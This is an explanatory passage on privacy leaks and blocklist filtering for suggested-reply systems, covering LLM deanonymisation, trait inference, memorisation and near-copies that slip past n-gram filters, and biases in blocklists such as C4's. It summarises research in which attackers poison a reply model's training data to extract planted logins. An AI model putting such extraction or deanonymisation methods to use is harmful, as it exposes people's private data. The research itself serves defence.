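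A language model then compared each record the attacker found with the original, fact by fact. By this measure, 74% of the information was still available after scrubbing, compared with 85% for the untouched text, a difference of about 11 percentage points. The untouched text scored below 100% partly because the attacker sometimes found the wrong record. The medical test put the tool at a disadvantage, because exam questions about imaginary patients probably contain few names to remove. However, the tool's score on the ChatGPT conversations was the same.

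The guess-and-rewrite method reduced correct matches in the medical collection to 54%. Synthetic records from a model trained with differential privacy leaked only about 10% of the information, even at a very loose privacy setting (ε = 1,024). But the records were almost useless. A language model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with the synthetic descriptions, 44% with no description and 69% with the originals.

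Xin and colleagues' attacker had to know something about the target beforehand. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) dropped that requirement in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They summarised the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed names, usernames and links. Language models with web search then identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. In a second test, on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the models appeared to identify 9 of 33, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

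People who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are easier to identify than most. The attack also drew on each user's whole posting history. It therefore has little bearing on a response set, which separates sentences from their authors, but is highly relevant to a scrubbed mail archive, which may hold years of one person's messages. *RAT-Bench*'s Malaysian successor, *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), concludes that developers should test anonymised text against re-identification attempts and not just count the strings removed.

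### Traits inferred from style and content

An attacker can also learn about people without knowing their names. The message "Can't do Thursday, I've got the school run and then a night on the ward" suggests a parent who works in a hospital, though it states neither fact.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models infer personal traits from text. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight traits, including location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the labels 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

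The researchers then ran the comments through an Azure tool set to remove places, ages, dates, organisations and several other types of detail. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The tool helped most with traits that people had stated almost outright, cutting accuracy across the traits tested from 85% to 44%. For the traits that the human labellers had found hardest to work out, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, though there were few examples of these. The labels were inferences by human readers, so the test shows that GPT-4 reads clues about as well as people do, and some of the conclusions it shared with the labellers may have been wrong.

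In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed every message in which software detected an explicit statement about the writer's identity, such as "Being a 22-year-old student". An open language model, Llama 3.3, then guessed the three traits from the remaining messages. Checked against the self-reports, its guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

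The result for country is less striking than it looks because many Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, and the filter targeted statements about identity, so some place names may have stayed in. The model also classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as living elsewhere, often in America or Britain, and it correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella traced these mistakes to stereotypes, such as an association between technical topics and men. Even after scrubbing, then, a model can infer some people's personal details and get other people's wrong. A generative reply system that makes the same mistake might draft a message addressing a female engineer as "sir".

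Newer models can sometimes name the writer from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the writers of 55% of 15,136 unpublished peer reviews and the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Nobody had published who wrote the reviews, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

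Suggested replies are mostly safe from author identification because they are short and most mail users have published little. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500 words. In a test with five attempts per Reddit comment, it was right every time for 93% of comments from the users most familiar to it and 0.4% of comments from unfamiliar users. A five-word reply from an unfamiliar user contains almost no evidence of who wrote it. But removing the signature from a well-known blogger's long emails would not make them anonymous.

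### Secrets that many people share

Suppose a company tells 600 employees that it will close its Leeds office, and they all write "Keep the closure quiet until Monday" to one another. The sentence contains no name, and enough people wrote it to pass a frequency threshold. A sentence written by 600 users has about a 99% chance of release under the example settings in the previous section, where each user contributes 100 phrases.

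As with the door code in the previous section, differential privacy doesn't prevent this. If we ignore δ, it guarantees that the data of a group of *g* people changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*g*ε</sup>. With ε = 4 and ten people, that factor is *e*<sup>40</sup>, or more than 10<sup>17</sup>. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that loose gives no practical protection.

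A developer could count organisations instead of people and require a phrase to come from, say, 20 different companies. This would catch the Leeds sentence unless other companies were planning closures too. It works less well for personal accounts, where the software can't tell that several hundred users belong to the same church or patient group. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, write that "secrets have no borders" and that software for labelling names and grammar can't work out how far a secret extends. Human reviewers might miss the Leeds secret too, because they can't tell from the sentence which closure it refers to or whether the news is already out.

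### When the setting decides

"Congratulations on the pregnancy!" is a kind reply to a friend who has just shared her news, but copying her manager on it may disclose something she wasn't ready to tell him.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that the information stay secret. Five things determine whether a transfer fits: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, for example in confidence or because a law requires it. A diagnosis properly goes from patient to doctor and from doctor to specialist. A specialist who passes it to the patient's employer breaks the norm, even though the diagnosis is the same.

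A blocklist can't express such norms because its only input is the text. The congratulations should pass in the first setting and be blocked in the second, but the blocklist gives the same answer in both. It must therefore be wrong in one of them, and adding entries can only change which one.

A better filter would compute *f*(*s*, *c*). A reply system has part of *c*, namely the earlier messages and the list of recipients, but it usually has no information about whether the manager has already heard the news or whether the friend asked for discretion.

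Brown and colleagues argue that no developer can claim to protect privacy by scrubbing text, because nobody can specify in advance which passages are private, and a scrubber cautious enough to remove them all might leave almost nothing. They accept that scrubbing lowers the risk by some unknown amount. This is a strong argument against treating scrubbed text as safe, but a much weaker one against scrubbing itself. For example, a reply system should almost never offer one customer's card number to another, and a simple pattern catches most card numbers.

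Suggested replies also have a safeguard that released datasets lack, because the user sees each suggestion before sending it and often knows who has heard what. This works only if the user checks the recipients before tapping, which is the kind of effort the feature is meant to save.

### Memorised text and near-copies

A generative model can also reveal personal information from its training text to a stranger. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the words that come next in that text. If a passage occurs many times, those probabilities can become so high that the model reproduces the whole passage, which is called memorisation.

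One defence is an output filter that blocks exact copies. The programming assistant GitHub Copilot has offered such an option, which withholds suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter version that works while the model is writing:

1. Before release, software stores n-grams from the training text in a compact table. The table never misses an n-gram that it contains, but occasionally reports one that it doesn't.
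2. The model proposes its next token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. If the token would complete a stored n-gram, the software sets its probability to zero, and the model chooses another.

A filter that blocks every stored n-gram can still let through text that is very close to one. Suppose the training text contains "The code for the side gate at the clinic is 4417", and the filter blocks sequences of ten words. (Counting words instead of tokens keeps the example simple.) The model writes the first nine words. The filter rejects the tenth, "is", so the model writes a colon instead and continues with "4417". The output shares no ten-word sequence with the original but still reveals the gate code.

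Ippolito and colleagues saw the same thing in real output, where text passed the filters because the model had changed capital letters, misspelled a word, altered the spacing or written "&" for "and". The stricter filter made copies much less similar to the original on average, but it often changed only about one token in ten. Many of the close copies that remained were lists of numbers, which is worrying because phone numbers and access codes are also numbers.

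The researchers also measured how much memorisation an exact-match test misses. They counted a passage as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping n-grams that runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, counting near-copies doubled the memorisation they found in models without a filter. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

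Exact matching has two further weaknesses for suggested replies. "Gate code is 4417" has only four words, so a filter that matches ten-word sequences will never block it when it is the whole reply. Shortening the sequences to four words would catch it, but would also block "Sounds good to me", which must occur in any large collection of mail. Exact matching also misses rare text. Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so a code mentioned only twice wouldn't be in the table.

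Developers can make memorisation less likely by removing exact duplicates from the training text, but this leaves in information that people repeat in different words. Krčo and colleagues cite a 2024 study showing that models can still memorise from passages that are quite dissimilar.

In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested the danger in a reply system by training GPT-2, a small language model, on 100,000 scrubbed Reddit exchanges in which they had planted 100 invented logins. An attacker who used the reply service and had added a few messages to the training data recovered 17 of the logins, but recovered none without those messages. Training the model with differential privacy also stopped the logins from leaking, although one planted password leaked in two other tests.

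Jayaraman and colleagues showed that scrubbing doesn't prevent leaks, but not how often leaks happen in practice. They chose strings that their scrubber would miss and planted each one ten times. When they planted each string only once, none leaked through the service.

### What a response set prevents

A retrieval system avoids most of this because it can only show sentences from its response set. If no reply in the set contains the gate code "4417", no user will see it in an exact copy or a near-copy, and the system doesn't need an exact-match filter. Jayaraman and colleagues also describe fixed sets as safer than generation, though less useful.

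This protection depends on which sentences are in the set. If "Keep the closure quiet until Monday" gets past the threshold and the reviewers, the system may offer it to every user. A developer who learns of the mistake can delete the sentence in seconds, though. Removing a memorised passage from a generative model is much harder, and an output filter may miss near-copies of it.

A retrieval system could also leak information through its choice of reply. Suppose an outsider types "Is the Leeds office closing?" and the system suggests "Yes, unfortunately." Nobody would remove that reply from a response set, but the model may have ranked it first because it was trained on the employees' mail. A single suggestion is weak evidence, though. The same reply suits most questions about closures, so a model trained without any mail about Leeds might well suggest it too. A system like Smart Reply, which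 adds a negative reply when the leading candidates contain only positive ones, would probably also show a "no" beside it. Someone who could compare the rankings for many similar questions might learn more. Jayaraman and colleagues tested only generative models, so their results don't show how large this risk is.

Choosing replies from a response set does not prevent disclosures that depend on context. "Congratulations on the pregnancy!" could pass every filter because thousands of people write it and it names nobody. It discloses personal information only when it is sent to someone who doesn't know about the pregnancy.

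## Building and matching a list of offensive n-grams

Scrubbing and frequency thresholds remove little abusive text. "Get lost" contains no identifier to scrub, and enough people write it that it would pass any threshold. Developers usually start filtering such replies with a blocklist. Small decisions about its entries and matching rules can greatly change what it removes.

### Where lists come from

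Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, published the best-known public list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). It wrote the list to filter suggestions from its search box and recommendation software, and chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and it invited the public to contribute additions.

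Those additions were uneven. The list covers 28 languages and regional varieties, including Klingon, but *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports 403 entries for English, 66 for German and 31 for Thai. Entries are one to five words long.

Shutterstock's test suits a search box, where a missing suggestion means the user has to type a few more characters. But Google later used the list to build C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, and deleted every page that contained a listed term. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that many of those pages were harmless.

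Shutterstock's list is no longer maintained. Its successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, merges it with other lists and contains over 50,000 words in 75 languages. The English file has grown to 12,996 entries, many of them alternative spellings that people invented to get past filters. The compiler keeps 51 doubtful words, such as medical, religious and political terms, in a separate file for developers to decide on individually. The compiler also asks native speakers to review the lists. The lists are recommended as one signal of quality among several or as material for training a classifier.

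Companies also write their own lists, which reflect what would embarrass them as well as what would offend users. GitHub Copilot came with a list of 1,170 words that included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal", according to NYU's *Banned*. GitHub stored the words as hashes, codes calculated from the letters, so software can check a word against the list, but a person who opens the file can't read the entries without guessing them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who studied the list, thought some entries were meant to avoid embarrassment. Blocking "Israel" does little harm in a response set, since few stock replies mention it, but it would stop a generative system from suggesting "I'm flying to Israel on Sunday".

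A developer starting today would probably combine several sources. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, keeps a directory of public lists. The directory includes research by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, on how offensive the public finds particular words. Language models can also help sort candidate terms. *HALTT* (2026) uses one to pick out the words that are offensive in present-day usage.

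### A list built to a recall target

Most lists grow as people think of more words, without anyone measuring how much they catch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead started with a target for how much their list should remove. They wanted to know whether a language model behaves worse after training on text about misbehaving AI, so they needed a training collection with almost no such text. Their list covers a topic rather than abuse, but a developer could build a list of insults the same way.

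The researchers labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI systems or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people. They chose terms by hand, aiming to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the main collection and 7.88% of a smaller collection used in a later stage of training.

The filter excludes a document if it contains any of 221 distinctive terms, such as "Skynet" or "large language models". Another 128 terms, such as "robot", exclude a document only if it also contains one of 336 words such as "dangerous" or "kills". The lists of 128 and 336 have 464 entries in total but cover 43,008 possible pairs, far too many to be practical to write out by hand.

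The pairs also match by accident. A review of a pool-cleaning robot that kills algae would be filtered out, because a pair matches wherever its two words occur in the document. Tice and colleagues accepted such mistakes to increase recall, and say their list is probably too crude for training a commercial model. In a five-word reply, the two words must be close together, so a match is better evidence that they are related.

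A developer can reach 100% recall on a set of labelled examples by adding terms until the list catches them all, but the list may still miss much of the unwanted text elsewhere. A fair test of whether the list meets a recall target uses a second set of labelled examples that nobody consulted while writing it.

### Matching a reply against the list

Suppose the list contains "go to hell", and a user has written "Oh, go to HELL!!" The software works in four steps:

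1. **Normalise.** It converts the text to a standard form, here by changing capitals to lower case.
2. **Split.** It divides the text into words and discards the punctuation, which leaves "oh", "go", "to" and "hell".
3. **Look up.** It checks every n-gram against the list, up to the length of the longest entry. "Go to hell" matches.
4. **Decide.** It applies a rule about what to remove.

The entries must go through the same normalisation as the text. Otherwise, an entry with a capital letter would never match anything.

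Normalisation can also undo disguises such as "h3ll" and "helllll", but any rule that merges two spellings may also merge two different words. If the software deletes apostrophes, "He'll be there at six" becomes "hell be there at six". If it reduces every repeated letter to one, "hell" and "heel" both become "hel". Reducing only runs of three or more letters to two keeps those two words distinct and still catches "helllll", but it turns "heeell" into "heell", which matches nothing. A cautious developer would check both the original and normalised text and record which matched. The enlarged list instead includes many of the disguised spellings as separate entries.

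How the software splits text determines whether "hell" matches inside longer words. If it only searches for the letters, it finds them in "hello", "shell" and "Michelle", and the reply system can't say "hello". Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. IFTAS gives the example of a filter that turns "assistance" into "\*\*\*istance".

C4's matching code, published with Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, avoids most of these errors with a regular expression. For the single entry "hell", it would be

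`[^a-z](hell)[^a-z]`

where `[^a-z]` stands for any character other than a lower-case English letter. "Go to hell!" matches because there is a space on one side and an exclamation mark on the other. "Hello" does not.

The expression has two faults that matter more for replies than for web pages. It requires a character on each side of the word, so it misses a listed word at the start of a text, such as "Hell" in "Hell no". It also treats accented letters as boundaries, so an entry for "damn" would match the French word "damné". Splitting the text into words first, with software that recognises accented letters, avoids both faults.

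Developers can apply different matching rules to different entries. *FLUX* (2026), a collection of web text for training language models, has three lists for checking web addresses, where words often run together. Terms on the first list count only as separate words, terms on the second count even inside other words, and the third list requires two matches. For replies, a long, distinctive obscenity could safely match anywhere, while "hell" should match only as a whole word.

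The lookup is fast. If the longest entry has five words, a ten-word reply has 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 n-grams to check. Software can keep the list in a hash table, which takes about the same time to search whether it has 400 entries or 13,000.

### How much to remove after a match

After a match, the developer can remove the phrase, the sentence around it, or the whole document. Removing only the phrase keeps the most text, but as with scrubbing, it can leave nonsense, such as "What the are you doing?", and can leave the hostile part of a message in place.

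Deleting whole documents is the safest option, but it discards by far the most text. In Dodge and colleagues' figures for C4, the list reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of nearly 8%, but it reduced the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so deleting every page with a match removes a larger share of long articles than short ones.

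Removing single sentences discards less text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied Shutterstock's list this way to web sentences that mentioned well-known people. This removed 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group of people. These figures aren't directly comparable with C4's, because the text was different and the researchers counted mentions, not tokens.

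Another option is to tolerate a few listed words in a long text. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, removes a text only if listed words make up more than a set share of it. One swear word in a 1,000-word article is 0.1% of the text, so the article would probably stay. This kind of threshold works badly for short replies, because one listed word makes up half of "Hell yes". In a response set, one match is normally enough to remove the whole reply.

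In conversation data, a blocklist can be matched against the reply, the messages before it, or both. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained *DialoGPT*, an early dialogue model from Microsoft, on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They dropped any exchange whose reply matched a phrase on a large blocklist, but did not apply this rule to the messages before the reply. Leaving those messages unfiltered makes sense, because a model that never sees an insult during training can't learn to answer one calmly. But it also leaves insults in the training text, and a model that learns from whole conversations may learn to write them.

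The developers also excluded many Reddit discussion boards that were likely to contain offensive material. Even so, the model occasionally produced toxic replies, so they withheld its reply-generation software.

### How long the entries should be

Some words are offensive nearly everywhere, and a one-word entry works well for them. "Kill" is harder. In the following invented replies, four are offensive and five are harmless:

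- **Offensive:** "Go kill yourself." "Please kill yourself." "Just kill your self." "I will kill you."
- **Harmless:** "Kill the lights." "You'll kill it tomorrow!" "Did you kill the old server?" "I'd kill for a coffee." "Don't kill yourself over this report."

The table shows how three possible entries perform on them.

| Entry | Replies flagged | Of these, offensive | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
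| "kill" | 9 | 4 | 44% | 100% |
| "kill yourself" | 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| "go kill yourself" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |

Lengthening an entry cannot raise recall, because every text that contains "go kill yourself" also contains "kill yourself" and "kill". It usually raises precision, but only if the added words are a sign of hostility. "Kill the" is much worse than "kill" because it matches two of the harmless replies and none of the offensive ones.

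A developer can recover some of the lost recall by listing many long phrases. Adding "kill you" and "kill your self" to "kill yourself" catches all four offensive replies and still flags only one harmless reply. But "I'll kill you if you spoil the surprise" would now also match, and someone has to think of each variant in advance.

The alternative is to block "kill" and list exceptions such as "kill the lights" and "kill it tomorrow". If a phrase is missing from the list of exceptions, the system loses a harmless reply, whereas a phrase missing from a list of threats lets an offensive reply through. Exceptions therefore suit a response set, which can easily spare a few harmless replies. A longer text can contain both an exception and a threat, as in "Kill the lights, then kill yourself", so the software should ignore only the "kill" inside the exception and still check the other one.

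### Other languages

English words have few forms, so a list can include them all. In Polish, the noun "idiota" ("idiot") has eleven forms, including "idioty", "idiotę", "idiocie" and "idiotami". This is why the Polish file in the enlarged list has 12,639 entries, nearly as many as the English one. A two-word insult takes more work to list because the adjective also changes its ending.

Software can instead reduce each word to its stem before looking it up, so that one entry covers every form. Harmless forms may then match too. For example, an entry for the stem "screw" would match both "We're screwed" and "I've packed the screws".

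German joins words into compounds, so an entry for "idiot" misses "Vollidiot" ("complete idiot") if the software matches only whole words. Matching parts of words catches "Vollidiot" but also flags the *Idiotikon*, a dictionary of Swiss German.

Chinese and Japanese mostly don't put spaces between words, so a rule that looks for spaces around an entry finds almost nothing. A contributor to *Censored pattern*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software, recommends matching these languages character by character. This brings back the Scunthorpe problem. The Chinese phrase 异性交往 ("socialising with the opposite sex") consists of the words 异性 ("opposite sex") and 交往 ("socialise"), but its two middle characters, 性交, mean "sexual intercourse". Software that first divides the text into words would avoid this match, but it makes other mistakes, particularly with slang that its developers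 didn't include.

A word can also be offensive in one language and ordinary in another. In German, "hell" means "bright", so an English list would remove "Das Zimmer ist hell" ("The room is bright"). Altemir Mariñas and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched 8.6 trillion tokens of multilingual training text for Shutterstock's terms. The French list produced about 202 million matches and the German list only 15 million. The most common French terms were "con" (an insult), "péter" ("to fart") and "bitte" (slang for "penis"). The search ignored accents and apparently covered text in every language, so most of the matches were probably Spanish and Italian "con" ("with"), the name Peter and German "bitte" ("please").

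Identifying each text's language and using only the matching list would reduce false matches, but short replies often give too little evidence of their language, and people borrow swear words from other languages, especially English. The enlarged list leaves any word in its English file out of the other files, so a developer who applied only the German file would miss English swearing in German messages. *From Data to Device* filters its German text with both the English and the German versions of Shutterstock's list. This catches borrowed words but risks false matches, though the paper's rule about the share of listed words makes these less damaging.

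Google also matched terms across languages in its search suggestions. According to eWeek's *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete*, a Russian swear word could lead Google to remove a phrase that contained the same word in English letters. Google could also remove a harmlessly worded search if its results looked pornographic, which a blocklist can't do.

### Counting the mistakes

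Suppose a developer has a million candidate replies, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are offensive. The table compares two invented lists, a broad one made up mostly of single words and a narrow one mostly of longer phrases.

| | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Offensive replies removed | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Acceptable replies removed | 19,900 | 995 |
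| Offensive replies missed | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 17% | 72% |
| Offensive share of the remaining replies | 0.10% | 0.25% |

The broad list removes about five acceptable replies for every offensive one, mainly because offensive replies are so rare. If *p* is the offensive share of the replies, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

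Real filters can do worse. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content flagged by four filters, including Shutterstock's list. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share might be lower in an ordinary sample.

For a response set, the broad list is still the better choice. It leaves 975,100 acceptable replies, and the developer needs only tens of thousands. If the developer picked 30,000 of the remaining replies at random, about the size of Skype's response set, roughly 31 would be offensive after filtering with the broad list and 75 after filtering with the narrow one. Either number is too high for release without further checks.

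The choice is less clear for a generative system's output, where each wrong removal leaves a user without a reply. A developer might use the narrow list here and rely on other filters to catch offensive text it misses.

### Why developers still use lists

Matching text against a list takes little computation. A million ten-word replies, at 40 lookups each, need 40 million lookups, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. This speed also makes a list useful as a first pass before a slower filter. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a list this way to remove unwanted topics from training data. Only documents with several listed terms go on to a trained classifier, so about 92% of all documents need no second check.

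Lists are also easy to repair. If users complain about "leave me be", a developer can add the phrase, search the response set and delete every match within minutes. Correcting a trained classifier usually means collecting examples, retraining it and checking that its other decisions haven't got worse. A new list entry can also block acceptable replies, as "con" would in a system that handles Spanish, where it means "with". This is easy to predict, because the developer can run the entry over a stored sample of acceptable replies before release and see which ones it would remove.

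A given blocklist always produces the same result for the same text, and each decision is easy to explain. If a user asks why a reply disappeared, the developer can name the entry that matched, and a reviewer can dispute whether that entry belongs on the list.

This simplicity is especially useful when engineers can't read the mail they are filtering. Software can count the matches for each entry and report only the totals, preferably with noise or a minimum count to protect rare phrases. If one entry suddenly accounts for half of all removals, it is probably matching an ordinary word, and engineers can spot this without reading any messages. They can't use the totals to find abuse that the list misses, because the software counts only phrases on the list.

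## Harmless text that blocklists remove

The broad list in the previous section's example removed about five acceptable replies for every offensive one. Studies of real filters show that such losses fall much more heavily on some groups than on others.

### What C4's blocklist deleted

The best-known evidence comes from C4, a collection of web pages that Google filtered with Shutterstock's blocklist. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through all the same filters except the blocklist. They found that the blocklist had removed about 30 million pages.

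The researchers used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving extra weight to words that few pages contain. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since some clusters consisted of hate speech and a cluster about politics can include abusive pages.

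Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "female", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, comes to

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{page mentions the term})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" studied the blocklist used to filter C4, a web text dataset, and calculated the pointwise mutual information between a page mentioning an identity term and the blocklist removing that page. This score is zero if the blocklist removes pages with the term at the average rate and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation scored higher than terms for race or ethnicity.

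A high score doesn't prove that the removals were wrong, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the removals were defensible. The sample was small, and either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list contains "sex", and C4's matching code treats a hyphen as the edge of a word, so "same-sex" counts as a match.

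### Removal by dialect

In their audit, Dodge and colleagues labelled every page with its most likely dialect of English and compared how many pages in each dialect the blocklist removed.

| Label | Pages removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

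The labels came from a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They trained it on 59.2 million American tweets from 2013, matched with census data on the neighbourhoods where people sent them. The model learned how often each word occurs in language associated with black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. It ignores word order and has no information about the writer's own race.

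The model works well for African American English on Twitter. Of 31 spellings that linguists associate with the dialect, such as "sumn" for "something", it linked 30 to the right group. But Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what it had learned about Hispanic and Asian residents' language, and left both groups out of their later analysis. The 32% figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the 42% figure.

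Even the 42% figure has problems. Web pages are longer and more formal than tweets, and the model classed only about one page in 900 as African American English before the blocklist ran. If it wrongly gave just one in 2,000 other pages that label, nearly half the pages in that group would be there by mistake.

The dialect labels also depend partly on words in the blocklist. Shutterstock's list includes a form of the n-word that many black Americans use among themselves. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports it in about 2.25% of tweets in black-aligned language and 0.15% of those in white-aligned language. A page containing the word is more likely to get the African American label and certain to be removed, whoever wrote it. This inflates the 42%, but much of the difference is probably real, because people who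 use a listed word 15 times as often will lose more of their writing to the list.

The difference grows with page length. If the word occurred independently in each tweet at those rates, a page as long as 25 tweets, or roughly 230 words, would contain it 43% of the time in black-aligned language and 4% of the time in white-aligned language. Both figures are too high because writers use such words in bursts. Still, a list that deletes few short replies can delete a large share of long pages by the same people.

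The audit may understate the loss of dialect text, because both versions of C4 had already dropped any page that software did not classify as English with 99% confidence. That filter may have removed blogs and forums written in dialect. When Blodgett and colleagues tested a similar tool, it classed 13.2% of black-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones, and nearly all the rejected tweets they checked were in English. Smart Reply's preprocessing also discards non-English text, so it could make the same mistake.

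Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web collections. They argue that whether a word offends depends on the speaker and the setting, and that hateful text often contains no listed word. Their figures support this advice for a crude list that deletes whole pages, but don't show how a carefully tested list would perform on five-word replies.

### The 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues tested more filters on newer web pages. Two were lists: Shutterstock's, which contains mainly sexual terms, and a version of Hatebase, which contains mainly racist and misogynist terms. Two were classifiers, Dolma's and HateBERT. The researchers also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a language model's inputs or outputs while people use it.

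They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, and 257,210 sentences from the same pages that none had. Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of the unflagged sentences "unsafe", many of them for matters that the filters were not built to detect, such as privacy. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups. It omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

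| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
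| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The paper describes these as rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not removal rates for the web as a whole. If so, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to about 77%. The figures are safer for comparing groups than for estimating how much text the filters would remove. Even the comparisons need care, because a group that filters rarely flag could still have a high rate among its few flagged sentences. The figures for Central America are so high that many of the sentences were probably alike, for example sexual adverts.

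The audit broadly confirms the earlier pattern for Shutterstock's list, which flagged mentions of women and of transgender and non-binary people more often than mentions of men and cisgender people. The guardrails mostly did the same, though two of the three flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. Hatebase, however, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women as often as mentions of men. The audit did not test dialect, so the 42% figure still comes only from the C4 study.

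Neither audit measured false positive rates by group. Some of the flagged sentences about women and transgender people were surely pornographic, which may partly explain a higher flag rate. The two student annotators would have kept most of the content the filter flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They agreed with each other on 85% of sentences. However, they were deciding what to keep in training data, and someone could reasonably keep a sentence about sex work there but not want it as a suggested reply.

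### Why harmless text matches

Many listed words have an ordinary meaning as well as an offensive one. "Sex" appears on medical forms and in discrimination law. In their earlier study of sentences that named people, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Shutterstock's five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Many of the matches for "dick" were probably the man's name. Hatebase's top five included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so it would flag many history books and wedding announcements.

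Blocklists can also remove more of one group's text because of its subject matter. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in that study and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornographic actor was the occupation that filters removed most often for Western women, although it was not among their most common occupations overall.

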